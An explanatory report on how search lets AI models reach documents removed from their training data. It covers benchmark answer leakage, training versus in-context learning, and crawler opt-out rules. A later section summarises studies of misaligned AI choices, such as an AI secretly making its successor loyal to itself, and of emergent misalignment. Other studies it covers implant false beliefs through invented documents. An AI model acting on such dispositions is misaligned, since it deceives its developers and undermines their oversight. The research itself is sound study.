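Date filters can be very unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues used them to search for pages from before certain events. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page directly revealed the answer. Researchers testing what an agent can do without a document therefore can't assume that a date filter has hidden it.

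### Six medical benchmarks

A link to a dataset doesn't tell a researcher whether the agent saw the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguished three levels of leakage:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include a link that suggests a test, such as one with the test's name in its address.
- *Question-context leakage*: the agent retrieves the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
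- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

They detected the first level by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. For the third, they used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether the page contained both the question and the answer. When people checked its judgments on two of the tests, about 95% and 100% of the leaks it reported were real. On the one test where they also looked for leaks it had missed, it had caught 83% of the leaks.

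Wang and colleagues mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. They gave it six medical tests and left out the shorter half of the questions in two of them. The table's second and third columns add up groups of questions that Wang and colleagues report separately.

| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without search |
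|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 95% | 87% | 72% |
| MMLU, medical parts | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 74% | 41% | 28% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 100% | 25% | 15% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 89% | 76% | 73% |

The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. Exam-preparation sites, flashcard collections and forums widely reproduce these questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The newest tests leaked much less, but all had some leaks. One source of the MedXpertQA leaks was a research paper that printed some of the questions.

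An agent can find an answer key and still choose wrongly. On MedXpertQA, the agent tested by Wang and colleagues was right on only 72.73% of the 22 questions for which it found the answer but no separate page with just the question. On Medbullets, it was right on one of two such questions. These results contradict their statement that the agent reached over 95% accuracy after an answer leak, however difficult the test. One reason they give for the errors is that websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which can mislead the agent at first.

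The answers still helped a great deal. Wang and colleagues checked the agent's provisional answer on the turn when it found the key and again one turn later. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA and from 8% to 48% on MedXpertQA. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers counted a turn without an answer as wrong.

They also used a method from medical statistics, the Cox model, which estimates how an event changes the chance of some outcome over time:

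$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 x_1(t) + \beta_2 x_2(t) + \beta_3 x_3(t)\big)$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the chance that the agent reaches the correct answer at turn *t* if it hasn't done so already, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is that chance with no leak. Each *x* stands for one of the three levels of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered it, and exp(*β*) is the factor by which that leak multiplies the chance. For explicit answers, the factor ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six tests. For metadata, it was below 1 on five of them, so agents that had seen a suspicious link usually progressed more slowly.

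That result may reflect the detector more than actual leaks. The list of patterns included all of GitHub, which hosts code and data of every kind, and any address containing "test" or "question". Agents may also collect more such links on hard questions because they search for longer.

On the four tests with a clear result, when the agent had retrieved the wording of a leaked question, it was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer in a later turn as when it had not. A page that quotes one sentence of a removed document could likewise help the agent search for a full copy.

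Wang and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by up to 4%, on HLE, but don't show how they calculated the figure. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions without any metadata leak, 20.8%. But only three of the 149 questions had leaked answers, so copying answers could have added at most about two percentage points. On MedMCQA, which had a much larger sample, the agent scored about 85% on questions without a leaked answer and 87% overall. If questions with and without leaked answers were equally hard, the leaked answers added about 2.5 points.

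### The search tool makes a large difference

Wang and colleagues gave three commercial agents the first 100 MedQA questions and checked by hand whether the pages they visited contained both the question and its answer. Gemini Deep Research opened such a page for 60 questions, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu for none. The researchers suggest that Step's search engine favours Chinese sources and that Valyu's draws on selected collections such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

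Valyu's clean result depended on the test. When the researchers gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset built from PubMed articles, it found leaked material for most of them. The paper gives the figure as 78% in one place and 65 of 100 in another. A restricted search tool hides a document only if its collection lacks it, and the tool may be especially good at finding documents in the field it covers.

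Gemini answered 99% of the MedQA questions correctly with search and 97% without, so the leaks barely raised its score. It may have known the medicine, or it may have memorised the answers in training, as MedQA has been public since 2020. Jacovi and colleagues recommend assuming that developers have trained on any test that a crawler can reach.

This limits all of these studies as evidence about removal. They show that search can reach material that somebody wanted to keep away from models, and some show how often. But the models may also have been trained on the same questions, so the studies can't show how a model behaves when search is its only source. A model that has partly memorized a question may also write a better search query for it.

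### Searching for what the model already suspects

*LiveBrowseComp* reports experiments on how much agents depend on such memories. The researchers had agents answer questions from BrowseComp, a test that should require long searches, without any tools. They gave each model four attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%.

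With search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points, reaching 69.8%, and MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5, reaching 73.0%. The gap between them shrank from 24 points in recall without search to about 3 with it. The models differ in many other ways, including size, but the formula for *P*(use) predicts this pattern when search is effective.

The researchers then gave six models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. The tool returned only irrelevant or misleading documents. The agents' average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with them, though they should have done about as well as they did from memory. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

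In the formula, this is the case where *f* is zero, so use should equal recall. But the formula doesn't account for how a failed search can make a model abandon a correct memory, at least when the results contain plausible alternatives.

The researchers traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. Some of this information may have been inferred from earlier pages, and would also be counted as the model's own. Still, the agents seem to have spent much of their time checking guesses.

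Even when a search returned a document that supported the answer, the information appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. *u* may be much lower in a long search, where the useful passage is one of many, than in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, where the abstract was the only text to read.

The LiveBrowseComp benchmark is designed to keep models from answering from memory. It has 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one obscure fact from the 90 days before its creation, such as a minor sports result or a newly disclosed software flaw. People checked that no older page could supply the recent information. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

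With tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new test, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but its results table shows drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the models' lower scores probably come from the loss of useful memories.

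Facts that are too new for training are a reasonable stand-in for removed documents, since the model can't recall either. Judging by the scores, current agents search for, find and correctly use missing information roughly 30–40% of the time on questions designed to be difficult. The researchers rejected any question that any of three people could solve within half an hour, so an ordinary question about a removed document would often be easier. An older document may also have had years to spread to other sites, while a minor event from last month may appear on only one or two.

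The comparison fits less well when a filter removes a whole field, such as medicine, because the model may not have learned which terms to search for. A model whose training data lacked only a particular football result has still learned what a football league is and which sites publish scores.

### Whether removal makes a model worse at searching

Some evidence about the value of background knowledge comes from *query expansion*, in which a language model adds words to a query before it goes to the search engine. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question directly and sorted the questions by whether it could answer them. They then compared how much the model's expansions improved the search in each group.

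They measured this with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The table shows how three kinds of expansion by Llama 3 8B changed a keyword search engine's score on MS MARCO, a set of real web queries.

| What the model adds | Model can't answer the question | Model can answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Related keywords | −1.6 | +1.6 |
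| An invented passage that answers the question | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| A rewording of the question | 0.0 | +1.8 |

When the model lacked the answer, its keywords and invented passages made the search results slightly worse. Rewording did no harm, presumably because it needs less knowledge of the subject. On biomedical questions, whether the model had the answer made little difference with the keyword engine. With an engine that compares vectors, an invented passage lowered the score by 10.0 points when the model lacked the answer and by 1.9 points when it had it.

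These results suggest that removal could lower *f* as well as *r*. However, they come from older models that wrote one query and never received the search results, and the two groups contained different questions. An agent can correct a bad first query or search with the user's own words. If the user gives the title of a removed paper, the model needs almost no knowledge to find it.

The words a model adds to a query are also less useful when the search engine is good. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 expansion methods with 24 retrieval systems and found that expansions helped weak systems but generally harmed strong ones. The paper suggests that the extra words add noise, which makes it harder to pick out the best documents. With a strong search engine, a filtered model that has nothing to add might therefore lose little,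 as long as it keeps its queries close to the question and doesn't invent terms.

Filtering could sometimes help a model find the removed document. A model with no memory of a subject has fewer guesses to follow up, and it may search on questions that an unfiltered model would answer from memory. Whether this makes up for poorer queries probably depends on how much the developer removed, such as one paper or a whole field.

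The effect could be large enough to matter. In the earlier invented example, an agent that always searches uses the removed material 73% of the time. If poorer queries lowered *f* from 0.8 to 0.6, that figure would fall to 56%.

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Both would use the same search engine over a fixed collection that includes the removed documents. Researchers would record separately whether a query returned the right document, whether the model opened it, and whether it answered correctly. Half of the questions would name the technical term and half would describe it in everyday language, since a model that doesn't know the term should do worse mainly on the second half.

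The researchers could then swap the queries, so that each model answers from the pages the other one found. If the filtered model improves with the unfiltered model's pages, the filter has made it worse at searching. If it does no better, the filter has made it worse at reading. The existing filtered models are probably too small for either this experiment or a hard open-book test.

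## How learning a text differs from reading it

A search agent that finds a removed document and reads it well can answer a question about it as correctly as a model that trained on it. Removing the document from training still limits its wider influence on the model. Models also draw different conclusions from the same text depending on whether they learned it in training or read it afterward.

### How far the influence reaches

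A text learned in training acts through the model's weights, so it can affect an answer without a search, and no link under the answer leads back to it. It can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of invented documents that all treated one false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Without precautions, the models mentioned the claim too often when answering unrelated questions. The researchers countered this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a marker.

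Training can also change abilities that have little to do with the text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. The models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Both experiments trained a model on one claim thousands of times, but a single article among billions of documents will usually have a far smaller effect.

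A retrieved text reaches fewer answers but can change each of them more. If *N* is the number of questions on which a text could matter, the expected number of answers it changes is

$$I_{\text{train}} = N\,\delta \qquad\qquad I_{\text{read}} = N\,g\,\Delta$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *δ* is the average change that training on the text makes to the probability of a given answer, *g* is the share of conversations in which the text reaches the context, and *Δ* is the change in that probability when it does. With invented values of *N* = 1,000,000, *δ* = 0.01, *g* = 0.02 and *Δ* = 0.30, training on the text changes about *Nδ* = 10,000 answers and reading it in context changes about *NgΔ* = 6,000. Removing the text from training would still leave the 6,000 changes that come from reading it.

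Text that a model reads is also easier to correct or remove than text it has learned. If a publisher corrects or withdraws a page, the change reaches a search agent as soon as the search engine updates its copy. Lewis and colleagues changed their system's answers about political leaders just by swapping one edition of Wikipedia for another. A model that learned the old version keeps it in its weights until the developer retrains it or tries unlearning, which can damage the model.

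### A fact learned in one direction

A model trained on a fact may not be able to use it in every form. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included 30 celebrities described in both orders, to hint to the model that such facts can be reversed.

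The table gives the share of correct answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Order of the fact | Trained, asked in the same order | Trained, asked in reverse | In the context, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

When the researchers gave the model the description of a celebrity whose name had always come before the description in the training data, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and other training settings didn't help. The in-context test was easier, since the prompt contained the statement, the question right after it and three worked examples. But the gap between 0% and 100% is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

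Berglund and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Training on "*A* is *B*" raises *p*(*B* | *A*; *θ*), the probability of *B* after *A*, but nothing in that update rewards predicting *A* after *B*. When the sentence is in the context, the model can read both names and start from either.

"The Reversal Curse" found a similar gap in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, which could explain the gap, but Meta's early Llama models had no such training and showed the same imbalance.

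These models are old, and the reversal curse depends partly on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear too rarely to turn up in both orders. Adding reversed copies of the text to the training data helped considerably.

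A keyword search engine can match names in either order. A query for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer son" can find a page that says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and the model can then infer that Tom Cruise is her son. If the web states a fact in only one order, a filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to answer questions about it that an unfiltered model without one can't.

### The same documents by both routes

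Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving the model much the same data both ways. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the documents in its context (only an eighth of them when the set was very large). They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the documents but were not stated in any of them. Most of the sets used nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the facts.

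The model answered reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when the statements about them were in its context, but after fine-tuning on those statements it almost never answered correctly. Another test used pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did better than chance on these after fine-tuning, but much better when it had the statements in its context.

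The gap was narrower in a larger, more realistic set of 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects. The articles kept real-world relations but replaced names and properties with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it could use related facts to reach the answer another way. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it can get from eagles to birds as well as from birds to eagles. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, reading the articles was hardly better than fine-tuning on them for working out the rest.

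Training came out ahead in several cases:

- With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning beat reading on some of the tests, including the one on combining statements.
- When a model first read the documents and wrote out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and the researchers added these to the training data, fine-tuning often did better than reading.
- On a made-up mathematical procedure, reading was generally better when there were few examples. But fine-tuning kept improving with more examples, while reading stayed about the same.

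The second case resembles well-known facts on the web, which many people restate and draw conclusions from. A model that trains on all those pages may learn to use such a fact flexibly. An obscure fact from a single page lacks those restatements and conclusions, so reading it probably has a larger advantage over training on it.

The model also became much worse at reversing the facts in its context when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words. A field's technical terms may be similarly unfamiliar to a model trained without that field, so the model may lose some of the usual advantage of reading. This is an inference, since Lampinen and colleagues did not test filtered models. They also fine-tuned models after their main training, and facts learned during main training may behave somewhat differently.

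### Evidence scattered over many documents

A model can sometimes learn a fact that none of its training documents states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Connecting the Dots* because a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data may leave hints to it throughout the remaining data.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities at least 2,000 km away. They did the same with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each city had about 5,000 statements, none of which gave its real name. They then asked the models which city each code name stood for, without any of these statements in the context. The models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about typical food there, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, even when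 the other choices came from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 did worse on all five of the study's tasks when it read the same kind of documents in its context, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. Raising the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little difference.

This comparison favours training because Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to show what training can do, made no effort to improve the prompts, and didn't let the model write out any reasoning before answering. GPT-4 did better at reading in their early trials. Current search agents can reason at length and run code, and finding a city from exact distances is ordinary geometry. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which one is the city.

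A search agent would find it harder to collect the evidence than to interpret it. No page says what City 50337 is, and each page that mentions the city gives only one distance. An agent asked to name the city would have to identify the distances as useful evidence and collect them before it could calculate anything.

Some conclusions also need more pages than a search returns. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, each training document reported flips of a coin, and the model had to learn whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds of 80% against 70% by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If a search returns ten pages with one flip each, and eight are heads, even odds become only about 1.3 to 1. With 120 flips in the same proportion, they become about 22 to 1. Training can add up evidence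 from every document in the dataset, whereas an agent that opens ten such pages has only ten flips. The agent could get all the evidence from one page if someone had published a table of the flips.

A model may still infer a removed fact from hints scattered through its training data if the filter misses them. If the filter catches the hints too, the model may not be able to recover the fact by searching, even though every hint is still online. Treutlein and colleagues found that models were unreliable at inferring facts from scattered training data, and thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together anything as complex as dangerous scientific knowledge.

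### When someone disputes the text

Slocum and colleagues compared putting a false claim in the prompt with putting it in the training data, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. For training, they used 40,000 invented documents per claim.

A model that had read the false baking temperature in its prompt or trained on it could use it in other tasks as well as direct answers, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. When the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns, models that had the claim in their prompt often gave it up, while models that had trained on it usually kept it and sometimes argued back. The trained belief was fragile only when the claim contradicted basic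 knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

Sutradhar and Roger found another difference in Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Models trained on the claim presented it as their own knowledge. Users can question a claim more easily when the answer gives its source, so reading has an advantage over training even when the text is wrong.

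Developers can remove this advantage through training. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about false facts, placing the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in its prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

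Most of these claims contradicted something the models had already learned, which wouldn't be the case for a filtered model reading a removed document. The closest match is claims about events after the model's training data ended. Even the specially trained models attributed these claims to the prompt more often than models trained directly on them did. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the models had no earlier knowledge of the events, so a filtered model might credit its source similarly.

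### Training text and behaviour

Training data can also affect a model's *dispositions*, its tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. Texts about artificial intelligence are a natural way to test this, because a model that answers as an AI assistant might imitate the AIs described in its training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One used ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including science fiction about unfriendly machines, and this affected about 9% of the data in the main training phase. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

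The models then received 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users intended. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI that designed it. The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

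| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets, but adding good examples reduced them far more. The filtered data contained hardly any text about an AI facing a serious decision, so the model had little to imitate. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread to the other scenarios.

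All four models then went through the same further training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on good examples also chose it much less often than the filtered model did.

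The harm from the bad examples didn't last in the same way. After the further training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only near the end of the main training, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted.

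The scenarios were simple choices between two options, so they measured which action a model selected, not whether it would carry that action out. The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. Larger developers use much more extensive later training, which might reduce or remove these differences.

Rathi and Radford trained models without medical tokens, then trained them to refuse medical questions. The refusals carried over to new questions better than an unfiltered model's did. A developer can therefore filter knowledge of a subject out of a model and still control how it responds to that subject.

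Text a model learns early can also change how it reacts to later training. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of some models to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied it with an artificial dataset, varying the share of one kind of example in the model's early training. On the hardest task, increasing that share from 32.5% to 100% raised the rate at which misbehaviour spread to other subjects from about 7% to about 15%, but it made little difference on the easiest task.

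*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes related work at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated emergent misalignment by training on documents that broke the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general. Tice and colleagues' good examples did not prevent it, so the content of the documents may matter a great deal.

### Whether reading changes behaviour too

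Text in the context can also change behaviour. Instructing Tice and colleagues' trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless made them choose misaligned actions less often. According to the title of a paper by Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), narrow examples in the context can produce broadly misaligned models. A search agent that reads many examples of bad behaviour might be affected similarly, though a web page that describes bad behaviour differs from a series of examples to copy.

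No published experiment appears to have compared how models behave after training on documents about AI behaviour with how they behave after reading the same documents in context. The closest is Slocum and colleagues' work on factual claims, where reading changed models' behaviour, but the change held up less well under challenge than the change from training. Dispositions might follow the same pattern.

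Training can also involve far more text than a model can read in context. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents to the training data, and a context of a million tokens would hold less than a five-thousandth of that. An agent booking a flight is also unlikely to have a page about a misaligned AI in its context, but a disposition learned in training can affect the booking without one.

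### One critical article by both routes

Suppose a newspaper reports that Norvale, a fictional dairy company, ignored an inspector's warnings about mould. Other sites copy and discuss the article a few hundred times. One model trains on this coverage and has no search tool. An otherwise identical model trains without the coverage but can search for it. The table is inferred from the experiments above, and nobody has tested this case.

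| Question | Trained on the coverage, no search | Trained without it, with search |
|---|---|---|
| What has the press reported about Norvale's safety record? | Probably recalls the main accusation, perhaps with wrong details and without a source | Probably finds the article and can link to it |
| Which company ignored this inspector's warnings? (giving the inspector's name) | May fail if the coverage always named the company first | Probably finds the article through the inspector's name |
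| Which dairies could supply my café? | May leave Norvale out without explaining why | Takes the accusation into account only if the search brings it up |
| Can you write an advertisement for Norvale's yoghurt? | May write a slightly less warm text | Probably doesn't search, so the article has no effect |
| Is Norvale safe? (after the newspaper retracts the article) | May repeat the accusation until the developer trains a new model | Can find the retraction once the search engine has updated |

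If a user replies that Norvale denies everything, the model with the search tool will probably soften its answer more readily than the trained model, because it got the accusation from a page and not from training. The trained model could also learn something that no article reports. If hundreds of customers mention late deliveries in passing, it might come to associate Norvale with unreliability, while an agent that opens ten pages might find only one or two of the complaints.

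How well a model remembers a story depends partly on how much coverage of it was in the training data. If the data had included only the original article, the trained model might not remember it at all, and the model with the search tool would know more about Norvale's troubles.

If Norvale persuaded a developer to leave the coverage out of the next training set, the company might appear on more lists of suppliers, but anyone who asked a search agent about its safety record would still get the article.

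## Controls on what search and retrieval can reach

Norvale would do better to approach the newspaper that published the article, or the company that runs the search agent. Either can keep the article out of the model's context without changing the weights. In the formula for *P*(use), these controls mostly lower *f*, the probability that a search finds the material.

### Separate crawlers for training and search

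AI companies download web pages to collect training data, to build search indexes (the stored records of pages that a search engine looks through), and to answer individual users' questions. OpenAI and Anthropic use a differently named program for each purpose, so a site owner can write a separate rule for each in robots.txt. Google does not separate the three purposes as clearly.

| Company | Training | Search index | Pages opened for a user |
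|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (a setting, not a crawler) | Googlebot | Google-Agent and several others |

If a site blocks OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI leaves it out of ChatGPT's search answers, although a plain link to the site may still appear. The block takes effect in about a day. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may download a page once and use it for both training and search.

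Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies when a program fetches a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had placed ChatGPT-User under those rules, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic promises that all three of its programs, including Claude-User, will follow robots.txt. It uses a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers that Claude operates to carry out tasks. Google introduced a similar name, Google-Agent, in March 2026, according to Google's *Changelog*.

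Google-Extended is a rule that governs what Google may do with pages its existing crawlers download. It covers both training future Gemini models and *grounding* in the Gemini app. Grounding means giving the model text from the search index while it answers. A site therefore can't refuse Gemini training and still let the Gemini app quote it.

Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from Google Search, or from AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that generate answers within Search. Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, has a separate switch for these two features. PPC Land reports that this switch doesn't affect training.

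### A file that refuses training and allows quotation

Suppose a newspaper doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles but does want chatbots to quote and link to them. Its robots.txt file could look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-User
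User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Under these rules, ChatGPT, Claude, AI Overviews and AI Mode can find, open and quote the articles. The Gemini app can't, because the newspaper has blocked Google-Extended. To reach Gemini's readers, the newspaper would have to let its articles be used to train Gemini. The last group of rules is a new signal meant for all AI companies.

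With this file, a newspaper asks companies to keep its articles out of *θ* (the weights) but allows them in *c* (the context). The file applies only to future collection, so an article that a company downloaded last year may already be in its training data. It also does not cover copies on other sites. A newspaper that keeps its archive on a separate subdomain needs another file there.

### How often crawlers follow the rules

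A robots.txt file can't block a crawler. It only states what the owner wants, and a program that ignores it gets the page anyway.

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for managing AI bots, measured whether these bots followed sites' access rules in the first half of 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of the AI page-fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in a rule, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites.

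In these figures, TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even when the bot's operator hasn't promised to keep it off such pages. OpenAI, for example, makes no such promise for ChatGPT-User. The "nearly half" figure is a share of sites, so it doesn't show what share of requests broke the rules. TollBit can also count only the bots it identifies, so it may miss a program disguised as an ordinary browser.

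Many site owners haven't written a rule against AI agents that fetch pages at a user's request. Claude-User is disallowed by 9% of the European sites and 26% of the North American ones. For Perplexity's equivalent, the shares are 13% and 26%.

A website owner can block bots at the network level, which keeps a recognised bot from getting a page even if its operator ignores robots.txt. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, refuses connections from the bots it recognises. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with ads at newly added domains, while letting search crawlers through. Blocking agents may also stop a reader from using one to fetch an article.

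### A shared signal and a binding rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signals that every AI company could read. Its latest draft vocabulary, from September 2026, separates training from retrieval. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses that an owner could allow or refuse:

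- *AI Training* is using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- *AI Use* is giving content to a generative model as input, when the user hasn't provided it directly.
- *Search* is using content to select pages and direct people to them, with a link to the original and without generated summaries.

AI Training concerns *θ*, and AI Use concerns *c*. The line `train-ai=n, ai-use=y` would express roughly what the newspaper wants.

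The working group hasn't agreed on these definitions. One open question is whether a user who gives a chatbot a link has "directly" provided the linked page, which is similar to the disagreement over ChatGPT-User. Compliance would be voluntary even under a finished standard. Keller and Thomson let whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it, and state that preferences are not a security mechanism.

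On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a narrower draft that covers only training. It introduces `__usage_ai-training`, the name in the last group of the example file, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Under this draft, an ordinary rule for all crawlers doesn't count as a training preference, so owners have to add the new group.

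Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services. OpenAI plans to follow within months, Microsoft from 1 February 2027 and Google during 2027. They won't all give it the same meaning:

- Google will treat a refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that setting. A site that meant to refuse only training would also disappear from grounding in the Gemini app.
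- Microsoft will separate the two. Owners will be able to set a grounding preference for each page, and can refuse all grounding or only the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses.
- Anthropic will give priority to any rule that names ClaudeBot. If an old line allows ClaudeBot and the new group refuses training, Anthropic will follow the old line. Keller and Thomson's default for conflicting preferences is the reverse, since the most restrictive one wins.

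Kelley's draft has no official standing at the IETF and will lapse on 3 May 2027 unless someone revises it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that the companies that adopted it are imposing an unreviewed draft that falls far short of what publishers need.

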